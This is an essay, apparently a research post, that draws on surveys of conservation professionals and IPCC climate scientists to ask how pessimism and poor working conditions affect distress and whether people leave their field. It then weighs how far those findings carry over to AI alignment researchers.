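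Good news about conservation can easily become misleading. A Mongabay article on success stories celebrates the white rhino's recovery from about 50 animals to 20,000, but a photo caption on the same page warns that a massive poaching crisis threatens the rhinos. The article would have been more encouraging without the poaching, but less accurate.

### Whether conservation filled up with pessimists

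Papworth and colleagues found in 2017 that British conservation professionals were more optimistic than other British people. If Sheppard was right about the spiral, conservationists should have become gloomier than other people, though the study tested only something close to that prediction. It measured dispositional optimism, a fairly stable tendency to expect good things in life generally, on a scale from 0 to 24. The 171 conservation professionals averaged 15.2, compared with 13.5 for the 256 other people. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, so the average conservationist was more optimistic than roughly 65% of the comparison group.

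This is weak evidence against the spiral. Most of the comparison group came from a separate survey about gardening, and just over half of the participants in the conservation survey had followed links on social media. People can also be cheerful by nature and still expect extinctions, although the more cheerful conservationists in this survey tended to be more hopeful about the future of conservation. By contrast, AE Studio found that alignment researchers were more neurotic than the general population, but the two surveys measured different traits.

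Papworth and colleagues also compared people who had worked in conservation for different lengths of time. If pessimists quit sooner, people with long careers should be more optimistic than newcomers. They found no such pattern among the 264 conservation professionals in their study, who came from Britain and elsewhere.

Pessimists could leave at twice the rate of optimists, and a survey of 264 people could easily miss it. Suppose half of all newcomers are pessimists, and that 5% of pessimists and 2.5% of optimists leave each year. After ten years, pessimists would make up about 44% of those who remain, compared with 50% of newcomers. If the survey were split evenly between newcomers and ten-year veterans, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 12 points between the two groups.

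### What distress goes with

Pienkowski and colleagues ran a much larger survey between July 2019 and August 2020. They recruited 2,311 conservation professionals working in 122 countries, mostly through mailing lists, social media and conservation organisations. Respondents said how often they had experienced ten symptoms of psychological distress. The scores suggested moderate distress in 14.8% and severe distress in 13.0%.

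Nobody has a complete list of conservationists to sample from, so these percentages may not hold for the whole profession. A companion study, *Psychological distress and workplace risk inequalities among conservation professionals*, found moderate or severe distress in 28.9% of 280 staff at organisations in India, South Africa and Cambodia. That is close to the 27.8% in the larger survey, even though many of these staff worked in the field rather than at a desk.

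The larger survey is more useful for showing who was most distressed. It measured optimism about conservation separately from optimism about life, by asking how likely people thought the world was to meet various biodiversity goals within ten years. This is the closest equivalent in conservation to asking alignment researchers for their p(doom). The survey also measured the balance between effort and reward at work, in effect by dividing a person's average score on questions about effort, such as workload, by their average score on questions about rewards, such as respect and job security.

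| Comparison between respondents | Difference in distress (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation more optimistic about life | 0.29 lower |
| One standard deviation more optimistic about conservation | 0.05 lower |
| Satisfied with their own contribution, rather than dissatisfied | 0.24 lower |
| Satisfied with support from friends and family, rather than dissatisfied | 0.25 lower |
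| One standard deviation more effort relative to reward | 0.27 higher |
| Under constant time pressure from a heavy workload, rather than not | 0.11 higher |
| Five years in conservation, rather than 15 | 0.19 higher |

People with secure jobs were also less distressed, while those who thought their organisation might not exist in five years were more distressed. Pienkowski and colleagues concluded that conservationists may be troubled more by doubts about their own contribution than by the overall loss of nature. The researchers also think employers could help staff thrive even while environmental trends look dire.

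The figure of 0.05 probably understates how much outlook matters. For workload, the table compares people who agree that theirs is heavy with people who disagree. A similarly large difference in optimism about conservation might be two standard deviations, which would go with a difference of 0.10 in distress, about the same as for workload. The analysis also adjusted for effort and reward, and the rewards included satisfaction with one's own contribution. If pessimism distresses people by making their work feel pointless, this adjustment would remove part of its effect.

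Distress may also cause low satisfaction rather than result from it, because depressed people often underrate what they achieve. There is better evidence about working conditions. Pienkowski and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of eight studies that followed 84,963 employees in various jobs. Those who put in a lot of effort for little reward were more likely to develop poor mental health later.

Experienced conservationists were less distressed than newer ones, whereas therapists told Rodriguez they thought the strain of existential risk work built up over the years. Experienced conservationists may have more secure jobs, and people generally become less distressed with age. Distressed conservationists may also have left the field before the survey.

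### Two surveys of climate scientists

In October 2021, *Nature* surveyed the 233 living scientists who had written a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Only 92, about 40%, replied. Six in ten of those expected the world to warm by at least 3°C by the end of the century, far above the international goal of 1.5 to 2°C. Scientific American's *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021) reprints the results.

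More than 60% of the scientists said climate change had caused them anxiety, grief or other distress. Just under half had reconsidered major decisions, such as where to live or whether to have children. Paola Arias, a Colombian researcher, had decided not to have any. These are signs that the scientists take their forecasts seriously, but none of these responses is a decision to change career.

Even if none of the authors who didn't reply had felt such distress, about 24% of all 233 would have. That figure still can't be compared with the 28% of conservationists, because *Nature* asked about any distress over climate change, whereas the conservation survey scored how often people had particular symptoms.

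In January 2024, The Guardian contacted all 843 available lead authors and review editors of IPCC reports since 2018, and 380 (45%) replied (*‘Hopeless and broken’*). Of those who replied, 77% expected at least 2.5°C of warming, 42% expected more than 3°C, and only 6% thought warming would stay within 1.5°C. *Climate experts surveyed for views on future warming* (Lejtenyi, 2024) reports that most respondents in a separate survey of 211 IPCC authors also expected more than 2°C.

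The fall from 60% to 42% in the share expecting about 3°C doesn't show that climate scientists became more hopeful, because the two surveys differed. *Nature* asked about "at least" 3°C and surveyed people who had worked on the physical science, while The Guardian's group also included experts on economics and politics. Pessimism was widespread in both years, but the surveys don't show whether it was growing, so they can't be used to check whether recruitment fell as the outlook got worse.

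### Distress, thoughts of leaving and departure

The Guardian's interviews show that climate scientists can be distressed without leaving the field. Ruth Cerezo-Mota, a Mexican climate modeller, became depressed after a meeting in Singapore where other experts described how heatwaves, fires and floods were already hurting people. For a time she couldn't do anything. She recovered and went back to work, although she still expects 3°C of warming and considers that optimistic.

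Camille Parmesan, an ecologist in France, came closer to quitting. Around 2009, she felt that her career in climate research had made no difference. She loved singing and thought about working in a nightclub instead. She changed her mind after seeing how passionate the young activists were at the UN climate summit in Copenhagen, and decided to continue for them rather than for the politicians. Fifteen years later, she was still a researcher. Someone who surveyed her in early 2009 might have counted her as about to leave.

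Like the surveys of safety researchers, both climate surveys missed people who had already quit, especially those who quit young, since 89% of The Guardian's respondents were between 40 and 69. The surveys of conservationists also questioned each person only once. They can show that many pessimists stay, but not what share.

The climate surveys also bear on the view that pessimism moves people into policy. About two thirds of *Nature*'s respondents said they did some climate advocacy. Nearly all of these gave speeches or produced publications or videos about climate science, 40% had contacted lawmakers, and a quarter had joined demonstrations. They did this without giving up science, although some may have had less time for research. Yet nearly three quarters of all respondents thought the IPCC itself should stay out of advocacy. Pessimistic alignment researchers could also divide their time,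 supporting a treaty without leaving the field, though this would be harder for those whose employers are building the systems they want to stop.

The University of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute notes that research on climate change and mental health rarely looks at climate scientists. Even a good study of their distress would not show how many quit, because some distressed scientists stay in the field, as Cerezo-Mota and Parmesan did.

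### How far the comparison holds

Climate scientists can do their job well even if the planet warms by 3°C. When The Guardian asked climate scientists what was holding back action on climate change, almost three quarters blamed a lack of political will, 60% blamed corporate interests, and only 4% blamed a lack of scientific understanding. Cerezo-Mota says she keeps working so that powerful people can't claim they didn't know.

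Alignment researchers can take much less comfort from that. If alignment remains unsolved, their own field will have failed to produce what the world needed, so pessimism about the outcome is more likely to make them doubt the value of their work. In the conservation survey, the link between outlook and distress was fairly weak after controlling for other factors, but it could well be stronger in alignment.

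Some people in AI safety resemble climate scientists. A researcher who tests whether a model can detect that it is being watched is diagnosing a danger, and she depends on managers or governments to act on her results. She can do excellent work and be ignored, like the interpretability researcher in Yudkowsky's story about DeepMind. People who are pessimistic mainly because companies are racing one another also resemble climate scientists, since both groups blame politics and business more than science.

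Another difference is that climate scientists and conservationists can partly succeed, whereas many alignment pessimists expect everyone to either survive or die together. Henri Waisman, a French climate researcher, copes with despair by remembering that every tenth of a degree matters. According to the Guardian, each extra tenth means 140 million more people suffering in dangerous heat. Conservationists who fail to save a forest may still save the condor.

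Suppose a conservationist works on 20 species and has a 10% chance of saving each one. If the chances are independent, she can expect to save two and has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of saving at least one. An alignment researcher whose whole field has a 10% chance of success has a 90% chance of seeing it fail completely. The average chance of success is the same, but the conservationist will probably have a success to remember. She loses this advantage if all 20 species depend on the same forest, because then they are likely to survive or disappear together.

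Climate scientists can measure the temperature and conservationists can count condors. An alignment researcher can still lower the probability of catastrophe from 60% to 59%, but nobody can check whether it has fallen. She may have to rely on smaller successes, such as a probe that detects lies, and colleagues may dispute whether these are relevant to survival.

The timescales differ too. Parmesan had time to lose heart, recover and work for another 15 years. Someone who expects AGI in three years might not think a slow recovery is worth it, or might put off dealing with their distress because the work seems too urgent.

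Conservationists and climate scientists may also stay partly because they have fewer attractive alternatives. An alignment researcher with good programming skills can often earn far more by making AI more capable, while a specialist in bumblebees probably gets few offers of better-paid work. If so, alignment researchers could be more likely to leave than equally pessimistic conservationists. However, conservation is badly underfunded and many of its jobs are insecure, which should push people to leave.

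The finding about working conditions is the most likely to carry over to AI alignment research. People in many occupations suffer when they put in a lot of effort for little reward, and this doesn't depend on what kind of disaster they are trying to prevent. An organisation could offer longer contracts and reasonable workloads even if all its staff had a p(doom) of 90%.

The climate scientists also show that some people can do careful research for decades while expecting a very bad outcome. This is true however much the fields differ, but we can't infer from it how many alignment researchers could do the same.

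Structured hope is harder to transfer to AI alignment. It relies on clear successes, and even in conservation, its supporters have argued for it mainly from psychology and their own experience. An alignment researcher could honestly encourage a student by describing a method that made current models safer, but she couldn't point to an aligned superintelligent system.
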